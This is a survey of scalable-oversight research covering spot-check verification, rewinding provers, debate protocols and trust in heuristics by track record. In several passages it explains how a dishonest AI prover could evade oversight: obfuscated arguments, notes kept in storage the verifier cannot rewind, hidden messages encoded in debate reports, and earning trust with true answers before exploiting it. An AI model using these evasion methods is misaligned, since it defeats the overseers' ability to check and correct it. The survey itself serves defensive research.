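2. The prover shows that it knows a list of questions and answers that matches the root, and that the circuit, given those answers, asks exactly those questions and reaches the claimed output. The list already contains the answers, so this step involves no oracle and the prover can use a PCP-based method that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
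3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

The second step covers all the logic that connects the oracle's answers to the conclusion, so the prover can lie only about the answers themselves. Robustness means that a false conclusion requires more than a fraction ε of those answers to be wrong. If ε = 5% and the verifier asks the oracle 40 questions, the chance that none of them reveals a wrong answer is about 13%. With 90 questions, the chance falls below 1%, as before.

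A prover powerful enough to find two inputs with the same fingerprint could change its answers after seeing the sample. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a slower protocol that works against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier works backwards through the levels of questions, and its checks at each level establish only that the prover's later questions follow from some list close to the correct earlier answers. Many lists are close to the correct one, so a cheating prover could switch between them to suit the verifier's questions. The protocol prevents this by requiring the prover to send a checksum for each level at the start, chosen so that only one nearby list can match it.

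Chen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers all lie on a single low-degree polynomial, in which case one query is enough. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding its questions and another encoding the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at one random point. If even one recorded answer is wrong, the polynomials disagree with the oracle at almost every point. A fixed database can be extended into a polynomial of this kind. Nobody knows how to do the same for human judgement, though Chen and colleagues hope to extend the method to oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

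It is unclear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that human judges make mistakes anyway, so a conclusion means little if a few wrong answers would overturn it. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy works well against scattered mistakes, but much less well against a prover that chooses where to err. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and the AI answers each step in nine different wordings and takes the majority. Five wrong answers about the same step, out of 9,000 in total, can then ruin the conclusion. The overseer would need about 5,400 checks to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those five, compared with 990 checks without the redundancy. Chen and colleagues leave as an open problem which tasks redundancy can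 make robust.

Their protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to run it. An overseer who asks an AI to judge whether a code change is safe usually has no such description, because nobody has written down which questions the answer depends on. Chen and colleagues also list this case as an open problem.

### Rewinding the prover

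An overseer who runs the AI on its own computers can save the model's state and restore it later, an ability that ordinary cryptography doesn't assume. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to replace the hash tree.

The prover works out its full record of the computation but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves a snapshot of the prover and asks for one entry of the record. Before asking for another entry, it restores the snapshot, which erases the prover's memory of earlier questions. If the snapshot includes the source of any random choices the prover makes, the prover's reply about any given entry is the same whatever else the verifier has asked. Its replies are therefore fixed, as if it had written them all down in advance.

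The prover must also encode its record with an error-correcting code, which spreads any cheating in the circuit's logic over many entries. The verifier can then check the logic by reading a few entries, and still checks the oracle's answers by sampling. This works against a prover with unlimited computing power and needs no hash functions. Guan and colleagues think it is less prudent to rely on cryptographic assumptions than it used to be. They point to AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow algorithms for a basic logic problem must be. If correct, these results also give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

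Rewinding works only if it erases everything the prover learned after the snapshot. If the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind, it could write down each question, read its notes after the restoration, and fit its next answer to the earlier ones, and the guarantee would fail. An AI agent that can save files or message another running copy has such storage, so the overseer would have to block both during the check.

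| Protocol | Assumption | Queries to the oracle | Cheating provers it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with a hash tree | Robust computation | 2/ε | Those that can't break the hash function |
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | Robust computation | Roughly d/ε for d levels of questions | Any |
| Chen and colleagues, with polynomials | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | Those that can't break the cryptography |
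| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | Robust computation | Proportional to 1/ε | Any that the verifier can fully rewind |

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits. Their oracle is a six-pixel classifier with the same design as the judge in the first debate experiment. Each circuit queries this classifier about many random sets of six pixels from the same image and outputs whether most answers favour a given digit. The circuits had between 256 (2^8) and about 67 million (2^26) oracle gates.

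The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every circuit size, because the typical circuit kept its output with up to about 31% of the answers wrong. If 31% are wrong, k random checks all miss the errors with probability 0.69^k. Guan and colleagues wanted that probability to be at most 2^−41, which takes 77 checks. At the largest size, the circuit made 840,000 times as many queries as the verifier.

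The savings in computing time were smaller. The verifier was faster than running the circuit directly only once the circuit reached about seven million gates, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the circuit. These ratios understate the possible benefit because the experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table. If each query needed a person or a large model, the number of queries would matter far more than the protocol's own arithmetic.

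The experiment measured the resources the protocol uses and did not show that realistic oversight tasks are robust to wrong answers. Guan and colleagues used only images for which a small circuit gave the right digit and could tolerate at least an eighth of the answers being wrong. They point out that the verifier didn't really need a prover for these circuits, since it could have taken a similar number of random selections itself and counted the votes. The protocol becomes necessary when a circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment included no such circuits.

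### Does passing a random check justify belief?

An overseer who relies on spot-checks is left with a small probability of error. Philosophers of mathematics have argued for decades about whether a small probability of error is good enough to justify believing a theorem. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami 2020) describes their standard example, the Miller–Rabin test. To test whether a number n is prime, a computer picks k smaller numbers at random and does a short calculation with each. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the possible picks are "witnesses", meaning that the calculation proves n is composite. If the test finds no witness, it declares n prime. The chance that a composite number passes is below 1/4^k, which for ten picks is less than one in a million.

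As with any verifier, the share of composites among the numbers that pass also depends on how many composites are tested. Only about one in 230 whole numbers of up to 100 digits is prime. If someone tests randomly chosen numbers from this range with one pick each, the 1/4 bound alone would allow about 57 composites to pass for every prime. With ten picks each, it would allow about one composite for every 4,600 primes.

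Mathematicians don't accept a Miller–Rabin result as a proof that a number is prime. Fallis's *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) examines their practice of using only deductive proofs to establish that a claim is true. Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) summarises Fallis as arguing that mathematicians have no good epistemic grounds for rejecting probabilistic proofs, because they accept proofs that are incomplete, very long or partly done by computer. The proof of the Kepler conjecture supports Fallis. When it appeared in print, its referees had given up on certifying it completely, and the risk that it contained a mistake was surely greater than one in a million.

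One possible reply is that high probability isn't knowledge. *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* connects the dispute to a puzzle about lotteries. Someone who holds one of a million tickets has excellent evidence that it will lose, yet many people would hesitate to say that the holder knows this before the draw. If that hesitation is right, a number that passes the Miller–Rabin test might be almost certainly prime without anyone knowing that it is. An overseer has less reason to worry about this, because the decision to accept a step depends on how likely the step is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do.

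Easwaran defends mathematicians on other grounds. A deductive proof is transferable, meaning an expert can become convinced by reading it, without taking the author's word for anything. But a list of ten numbers that failed to expose n as composite is good evidence that n is prime only if the author picked them at random, and a reader can't tell that from the list. A deceptive author could take a composite n and search for ten numbers that fail to expose it.

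In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) argues that parts of Easwaran's definition don't suit the question, and that randomized arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. Readers can rerun Miller–Rabin with their own random numbers. In his own reply, *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011), Fallis accepts that the goals of mathematicians as a community matter, but argues that the benefits of transferability don't explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely.

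For oversight, Easwaran's point matters most when one party does the checking and another relies on the result. An overseer who personally picks the sample after the AI has committed to its answers doesn't have to trust anyone about how it was chosen. But a regulator who reads that a company checked 90 random steps and found no errors has to trust that the company drew only one sample. If 1% of samples from an argument for a false conclusion turn up no errors, a company that keeps drawing new samples will get a clean result after about a hundred attempts on average.

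Cryptographers face the same problem when a prover generates its own random challenges, because it can retry in private until it gets easy ones. Guan and colleagues compared their protocol with Flock, a proof system that works this way, whose default settings aim to make cheating take about 2^128 attempts. In their rewinding protocol, the verifier picks the challenges and the prover gets one attempt per run, so they considered an error probability of 2^−40 sufficient. A regulator could get similar protection by requiring the company to commit to the AI's answers before the regulator chooses the sample.

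## Debate over arguments with many layers

Single-prover protocols need a written description of the computation, but in a debate Alice supplies it as she goes, by splitting whichever sub-claim Bob disputes. Each debate follows a single path through the argument, so it can be far too long for anyone to read in full. But if the argument contains an error, the path has to lead to it.

### Errors that neither debater can find

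In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, using physics problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each judge had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easier physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. The researchers changed the rules to stop this, for example by letting debaters cross-examine an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

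One tactic survived all the changes. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, whose fatal error neither side could find.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A test like Miller–Rabin quickly shows that it is composite without revealing a factor. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. If the honest debater offers a proof that the primality test works, the dishonest one can likewise reply that some step must be wrong but it is hard to tell which.

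Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors. The judge had no such clue in the arguments about physics.

A debater can use a general recipe to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Together these two claims imply F. Exactly one of them is false, and nobody can tell which without settling A. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new, equally uncertain statement in place of A each time and never needing to know where the error is. This gives four statements with one error among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and checking one at random finds the error less than 0.1% of the time.

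An overseer can't reject every argument that looks like this, because honest ones can look the same. An expert may know an answer through concepts that took years to learn, but to persuade a layperson, the expert has to replace those concepts with a long chain of simple steps. Two of the honest physics arguments had reached about 30 statements each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The debaters' probabilities for a single statement differed by at most four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument that one debater thinks is probably sound and the other thinks probably has an error somewhere.

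Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers may only be able to trust an argument if following its branches at random would expose a false conclusion. Such an argument is either short enough for this method to find a single error, or built so that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores how Bob could try to show that Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, Alice probably can't answer such questions in the debate either. But Bob needs problems that he can already answer and that look just like the ones in the debate. He can't make them for some kinds of problem, such as finding an input for which a hash function gives one fixed output.

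### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the honest opponent's task. In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are off. Alice first answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Each round then goes as follows:

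1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, which together imply a new probability for the current claim. Alice gains if the new figure differs from the old one in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
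3. Alice picks the sub-claim with which the debate continues.

In the last round, a person's judgement of the remaining claim replaces Bob's new probabilities. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses when the truth is revealed.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into a hundred sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from an inconsistency. She then picks a sub-claim, which is almost certainly true, and Bob's estimate for it is only one percentage point too low. Alice gains almost nothing from this error, which shrinks to about a hundredth of a point if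 she obfuscates again in the next round.

A dishonest Bob can exploit the same freedom to spread doubt. If a true claim needs all hundred of its sub-claims, Bob can call it false, give each sub-claim a 99% chance, and be only slightly wrong about each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε. If all hundred sub-claims are essential, ρ is 100.

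The first version of this definition was wrong, and Chen, Li and Xun corrected it in July 2026. The first version limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to earlier ones. In the example, if the first 99 sub-claims are true, the last must be false, so Bob's conditional estimate for it is completely wrong even though his overall estimate is off by only one point. The first version therefore didn't cover this way of spreading doubt. The corrected version limits errors in each sub-claim's overall probability.

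The guarantee sets lower and upper bounds on Alice's average reward. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument with d layers earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any fixed strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small margin. Training Alice on this reward should therefore push her towards correct answers. If she can answer all the sub-claims on at least 99% of questions, and her arguments are stable on at least 99%, she answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly at equilibrium. Developers can also use her average reward to check whether training has worked.

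This equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so developers would have to retrain Bob several times each time they changed Alice. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so some false answers may get through.

Bob needs a network of at most about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² gates, where q is the number of sub-claims and n is the length of the question, and each gate may consult a copy of Alice. The factor 2^(3q) is about 4,000 for four sub-claims, a billion for ten, and 10^89 for 99. The guarantee is meaningful only if the margin η is smaller than Alice's honest reward, so extra layers also increase the bound on the number of gates.

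The proof builds Bob by correcting his estimates wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which take exponential time to find, so nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him some other way. UK AISI think an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable in general, and ask for natural assumptions that would permit a faster one.

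### Does this solve the problem?

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, but she still can't gain by lying.

Barnes replied in the comments that she was impressed by the technical work, but that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An overseer could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look the same, and she doesn't think the new protocol solves the examples from 2020. Irving agreed with her. The result is still valuable to an overseer who would rather reject a true claim than accept a false one, but it doesn't show how many true claims such an overseer would have to reject.

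Barnes sees two reasons for hope. First, the problem may be rare in practice, because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters of 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might recognise when the debaters would know which branch contained an error. For example, someone who understands why a primality test works can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, so if they find no error in the proof, there probably isn't one. But a person learns almost nothing by searching for the factors of RSA-2048 and failing to find them.

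There is little evidence about which case is typical. Irving thinks experiments since 2020, including those with model judges, have been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, one of the safety-case researchers, suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Researchers could then measure how often the debaters find stable arguments.

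The guarantee also assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows. Irving explained that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot counter.

### Choosing sub-claims by how much they matter

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's probability estimates with a calculated random choice. The parties first agree on a rule for working out whether a claim is true from the answers to its sub-claims. For example, they might accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. They also agree on a limit for ρ. The debate then runs as follows:

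1. Alice says whether the original claim is true.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. If the rule, applied to her answers, doesn't give the answer she has just defended, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for the rule and her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to the second step.
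5. After d layers, a person answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

The number ρ is the rule's fractional block sensitivity at Alice's answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that it is the same ρ as in their corrected stability condition. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if all their answers were reversed. To find ρ, Bob gives each sensitive block B a weight w(B) and makes the total as large as possible:

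ρ = maximum of Σ w(B), where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim, the blocks that contain it have a total weight of at most 1

If the conclusion has many small sensitive blocks that barely overlap, ρ is high, because a few fatal errors could hide in many different places. This is a linear program, and it has a partner, called its dual, with the same answer. The dual gives a weight t(i) to each sub-claim i:

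ρ = minimum of Σ t(i), where every t(i) ≥ 0 and the sub-claims in each sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the blocks and the second as hitting them. Bob uses the second program to choose which sub-claim to look at, picking sub-claim i with probability t(i)/ρ.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false. Correcting all the sub-claims she answered wrongly would change her false conclusion to the true one, so those sub-claims form a sensitive block. The block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks one of its sub-claims with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer. After d layers, the person is looking at a false answer, or Alice has already lost, with probability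 at least ρ^−d.

Bob needs to understand only how the answers combine, not which ones are wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives Alice no advantage over any other false argument with the same ρ. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question and every strategy of Alice's. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does.

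### The 99 papers

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. A majority needs 50, so if the conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33, because correcting errors there could only strengthen the conclusion. This gives ρ = 66/17, or just under 4. If the conclusion is false, a random choice among the 66 therefore finds a false answer at least a quarter of the time.

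If the verdict on each paper rests on 99 pieces of evidence, and each of those rests on 99 more, the full argument has 970,299 final questions. With three layers, the same two-thirds support at every layer, and ρ = 4, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 64. The chance that 293 independent debates all miss it is at most (63/64)^293, or about 1%. A person answers one question per debate, so this level of assurance takes 293 human answers.

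The cost depends heavily on how much support Alice has:

| Rule and Alice's answers in each layer | Errors needed to reverse the conclusion | ρ | Debates for 99% assurance at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority; 90 of 99 sub-claims true | 41 | 2.2 | 47 |
| Majority; 66 of 99 true | 17 | about 4 | 293 |
| Majority; 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All must be true; 99 of 99 true | 1 | 99 | about 4.5 million |

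When every sub-claim is essential, one debate may have only a 1 in 970,299 chance of catching a lie. This is no better than picking a final question at random, and it would take less work for people to answer all of them.

As with spot-checks, the overseer may have to tolerate a few failures. If people wrongly reject 1% of true answers, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates.

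If the AI systems can write out the whole argument, people can spend less time checking it. Alice gives all 970,299 final answers, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and a person checks that one. As Li and colleagues note, the debaters' work then grows with the size of the whole argument. Random choice becomes valuable when the argument is too long even for the AI systems to write out. Six layers of 99 give about 940 billion final questions, close to the trillion-step argument that no one could write out. At ρ = 4, about 19,000 debates would still give 99% assurance.

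### Why a better protocol can't avoid the cost

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with the same kind of access to human judgement. Their proof covers a checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question after hearing the answers to earlier ones. It assumes that all the final questions are different and that every layer has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ.

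The proof starts with a case in which Alice's conclusion is true and the checker asks at most m questions. The fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree is at least ρ^d. This means that sensitive blocks of final questions can be given weights that total at least ρ^d, while the blocks containing any one question have a total weight of at most 1. By averaging, there is a block from which the checker asks a question with probability at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the correct answers in that block would make the conclusion false, but a checker that asked none of those questions would see no difference.

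To be right at least 99% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.98ρ^d questions. With ρ = 4 and three layers, it needs at least 63 questions, compared with the debate's 293. With 99 essential sub-claims in each layer, the minimum rises to about 951,000.

The bound assumes that human judgement is an oracle, so a protocol that used some knowledge of how people reach their answers might avoid it. Li and colleagues also ask whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help. For a claim that White can force a win in chess, ρ is 30 for each layer in which Black has 30 possible replies, and five such layers give 24 million lines of play. A strong player doesn't choose replies at random, because some are obviously more dangerous. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent has no such guidance.

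### Steps on which everything hangs

Like Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues think people should distrust a conclusion that depends on a few imprecise human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers who combine the results of many studies often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

But real arguments usually have some step that the conclusion can't do without. UK AISI expect most practical computations to have at least one such step. For example, an AI might interpret a vague question and then give plenty of evidence for its answer, but that evidence is useless if it misread the question. The 2025 theorems assume such steps are known to everyone, which UK AISI consider unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Barnes likewise noted that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs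 every step.

Both were discussing the original definition, which required errors to shrink from one layer to the next. The corrected definition allows errors to grow but then requires more debates, and the number remains manageable with a single essential step. Suppose the conclusion about the 99 papers also depends on the sub-claim that the papers measured the right thing. Bob has to give this sub-claim a weight of 1, which raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9. He then picks it in about a fifth of his choices. If every layer had one such step, 99% assurance would take up to 574 debates instead of 293. Each further essential sub-claim adds 1 to ρ, so the method can handle a few of them but not thousands.

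A code change can easily have thousands of lines. If it is safe only when each of 4,000 lines is safe, ρ is 4,000 after a single layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the code could instead provide many overlapping tests, so that the argument still holds if any one test is in doubt. This makes the argument stable by changing what it establishes, since passing most of the tests is good evidence only that the code usually works. Independent evidence can make other arguments stable too, if the overseer can tell that it is independent.

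Debate also can't settle an essential step that ends in a question no person can answer. The guarantee assumes that every path leads to a question people answer correctly, and that people can confirm the agreed rule fits the claim. People must judge whether a majority of published papers is a good reason to believe something, and Bob never samples that judgement. If the field has a shared bias, Alice can be right about every sub-claim and still reach a false conclusion.

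Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can examine, from knowledge that comes from generalising over data. Christiano's example of the second kind is a model that learns to translate without any translated examples. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation that a person could follow. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world, and that theories of oversight should therefore centre on learning. If so, models of debate based on complexity theory describe the easier part of the problem.

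### What else a transcript conveys

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, can win honestly while choosing evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also blame the maintenance crew, though nobody debated who was at fault.

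A correct answer can carry a hidden message. For example, someone might ask Alice for any marked entry in a list where three quarters of the marked entries are in one half. If she picks one at random, the half it comes from is a clue to where most of the others are. But she can also deliberately choose a marked entry that signals something else, and her answer will still be correct.

Holland and colleagues analyse an earlier form of debate, in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a computation and Bob can challenge a report that is too far off. Both sides estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the judge has to tolerate small differences. Alice can encode a hidden yes-or-no fact by shifting all her reports slightly up or down. If the shift Δ is small enough, her chance of winning hardly changes. Over T rounds, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to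 Δ²T until she has revealed the whole fact.

In their setting, the shift guaranteed to be safe for her is less than 1 in 2,400, so this channel is slow, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after more than five million rounds. Choosing which true evidence to present, as in the bridge example, could reveal far more in a single sentence, but the theorem doesn't measure that.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a persistent drift across the last W reports, even if each report is acceptable by itself. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, but an Alice who shifts her reports by a constant amount wins less than 1% of the time if the shift is large enough for the new test to detect. A longer window exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check, and Alice could still encode the fact in other ways.

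In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice can't use this channel because she gives yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. But she still decides how to split each claim, and many different splits may pass Bob's test. In the example of the 99 papers, the judge would read 293 final questions, all written by Alice.

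## Trusting a heuristic because it has been right before

When a model has no argument for a claim that a debate could examine, the overseer can still check how often the model has been right. The overseer then trusts the process that produces the claims, regardless of the grounds for any single claim.

Ramanujan is the usual human example. A friend once read him a puzzle about a man on a street where the house numbers below his add up to the same total as those above it. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that gives every solution, and said he had known the answer's form as soon as he heard the problem.

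Alex Zhu, writing on an AI alignment forum, asked whether HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH") could know everything that Ramanujan knew by intuition. HCH is an idealised version of iterated amplification in which a person can put subquestions to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. Zhu accepted that explicit reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them, but he doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

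One commenter thought the legend was exaggerated. If the man lives at number x on a street of n houses, then x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions, so an expert could see the connection within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes Ramanujan worked out every step. If so, a committee might be able to retrace his reasoning. It is less likely to be able to do this for a trained network, because training keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not it resembles steps a person would take.

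### Knowing everything a heuristic knows

Zhu took his terms from Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which compares two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an observer. Write 𝔼¹ for the committee's expectations, 𝔼² for the heuristic's and 𝔼 for the observer's. The committee's beliefs dominate the heuristic's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

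𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Suppose a chess engine gives White a 70% chance of winning and the committee gives 60%. An observer who regards the committee as dominant will settle on about 60% after hearing both figures, because the committee's estimate already accounts for any information in the engine's.

A network doesn't list its beliefs, so somebody has to infer them. Christiano allows any reasonable method, such as assuming that a chess program is trying to win and working out what it must believe about the position. The committee *epistemically dominates* a computation if the committee's stated answers dominate the beliefs that any such method would ascribe to the computation. A family of question-answering systems is *ascription universal* if, for every computation, the version matched to that computation epistemically dominates it. Christiano hopes to achieve this with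 only slightly more computing power than the computation uses.

Dominance would be useful for safety because if an AI proposed a computer design with a hidden backdoor, a committee that dominated the AI would know about the backdoor too. But dominance depends on the observer's beliefs, so it gives the observer reason to expect that no trick will succeed, not proof that none will.

The committee can't become universal by ignoring heuristics it doesn't understand. Suppose a computer finds a simple program that labels a set of photographs correctly, then runs it on a new photograph. The new label is probably right, so an observer would have no reason to prefer the opinion of a committee that ignored it.

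Wei Dai guessed that the committee would have to reverse-engineer an artificial Ramanujan to learn how and why it worked. He doubted that this would take only a constant factor more computing power than running the heuristic, since the committee might first need a new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. One reply suggested that, for some purposes, the committee could reject any computation it couldn't understand within its computing budget. This is cautious, but the committee would give up the heuristics that an overseer most needs help with.

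Christiano answered that the committee may use an intuition "because it works". The committee has a further obligation only when the intuition also implies things that nobody can confirm from its track record. For example, mathematicians might come to trust Ramanujan's intuition because his checkable theorems keep turning out true, but that intuition might also suggest claims that they can't prove or refute. Christiano proposed handling these claims with ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

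### True everywhere, or only where someone can check

Let P be the process that produces the claims. One hypothesis is that all its claims are true. The checkable-cases hypothesis is that its claims are true wherever the overseer can check them, but often false elsewhere. Bayes' rule compares the two:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (chance of the results if P is right everywhere) / (chance of the results if P is right only where checkable)

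Under both hypotheses, every check will come out clean, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of clean checks changes the odds.

Checking does rule out other possibilities. Suppose the overseer also considers a third hypothesis, that P is wrong a tenth of the time on every kind of case, and then makes 100 checks without finding an error:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of 100 clean checks | Probability after |
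|---|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Right only where checkable | 10% | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong 10% of the time everywhere | 50% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The clean record has doubled the probability that P is reliable everywhere, and also the probability that it fails where nobody can check.

Wei Dai objected that the checkable-cases hypothesis might end up almost 50% likely, as it would if the two surviving hypotheses started out equally likely. He thought this was unsafe, especially for a scheme that has to rely on many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and said that a process that was merely wrong outside the checkable cases would probably not cause a catastrophe. He was more worried about a process with goals of its own, which gives true answers to earn trust and later exploits that trust. Until then, its record looks the same as an honest process's,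 so the committee would have to know what is going on inside it.

### Evidence that could separate the hypotheses

Christiano's proposal depends on the odds before checking. Bayesians often give simpler hypotheses higher prior probabilities, for example by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If it takes ten extra bits to specify where the checkable cases end, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of a process that is right everywhere over one that is right only on the checkable cases. This is roughly why people expect a law of physics that fits every measured orbit to hold for the next one.

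With a trained model, the boundary may take very few bits to describe, because the training already contains it. A model rewarded for answers people approve of could learn to give either true answers or answers people will accept, and the second rule isn't obviously more complicated. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. An overseer would have little reason to start at odds of 1,024 to 1 for such a model.

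Simplicity might help more when a heuristic's checkable and uncheckable outputs have a common explanation. Christiano imagines a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. The overseer can check only one entry, the prediction, but the other entries could be read as probabilities of other events. The table must satisfy logical constraints that link those events. If the whole table describes the real world, that explains both why the constraints fit and why the predictions are good, whereas these facts need separate explanations if only the prediction is meaningful. Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian would therefore learn to trust the other entries when they deserve it, but calls the argument speculative.

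An overseer can also audit cases that are normally too expensive to check. Suppose a company usually tests code changes automatically, but a team of experts could find out whether any given change is safe by studying it for a week. Suppose also that, if the checkable-cases hypothesis is true, a tenth of the "safe" verdicts that the tests can't check are false. Each time the experts pick one of these verdicts at random and confirm it, the odds of the hypothesis are multiplied by 0.9, so 44 confirmations in a row reduce the odds by a factor of about 100. As with spot-checks, the model must not know in advance which verdicts the team will audit.

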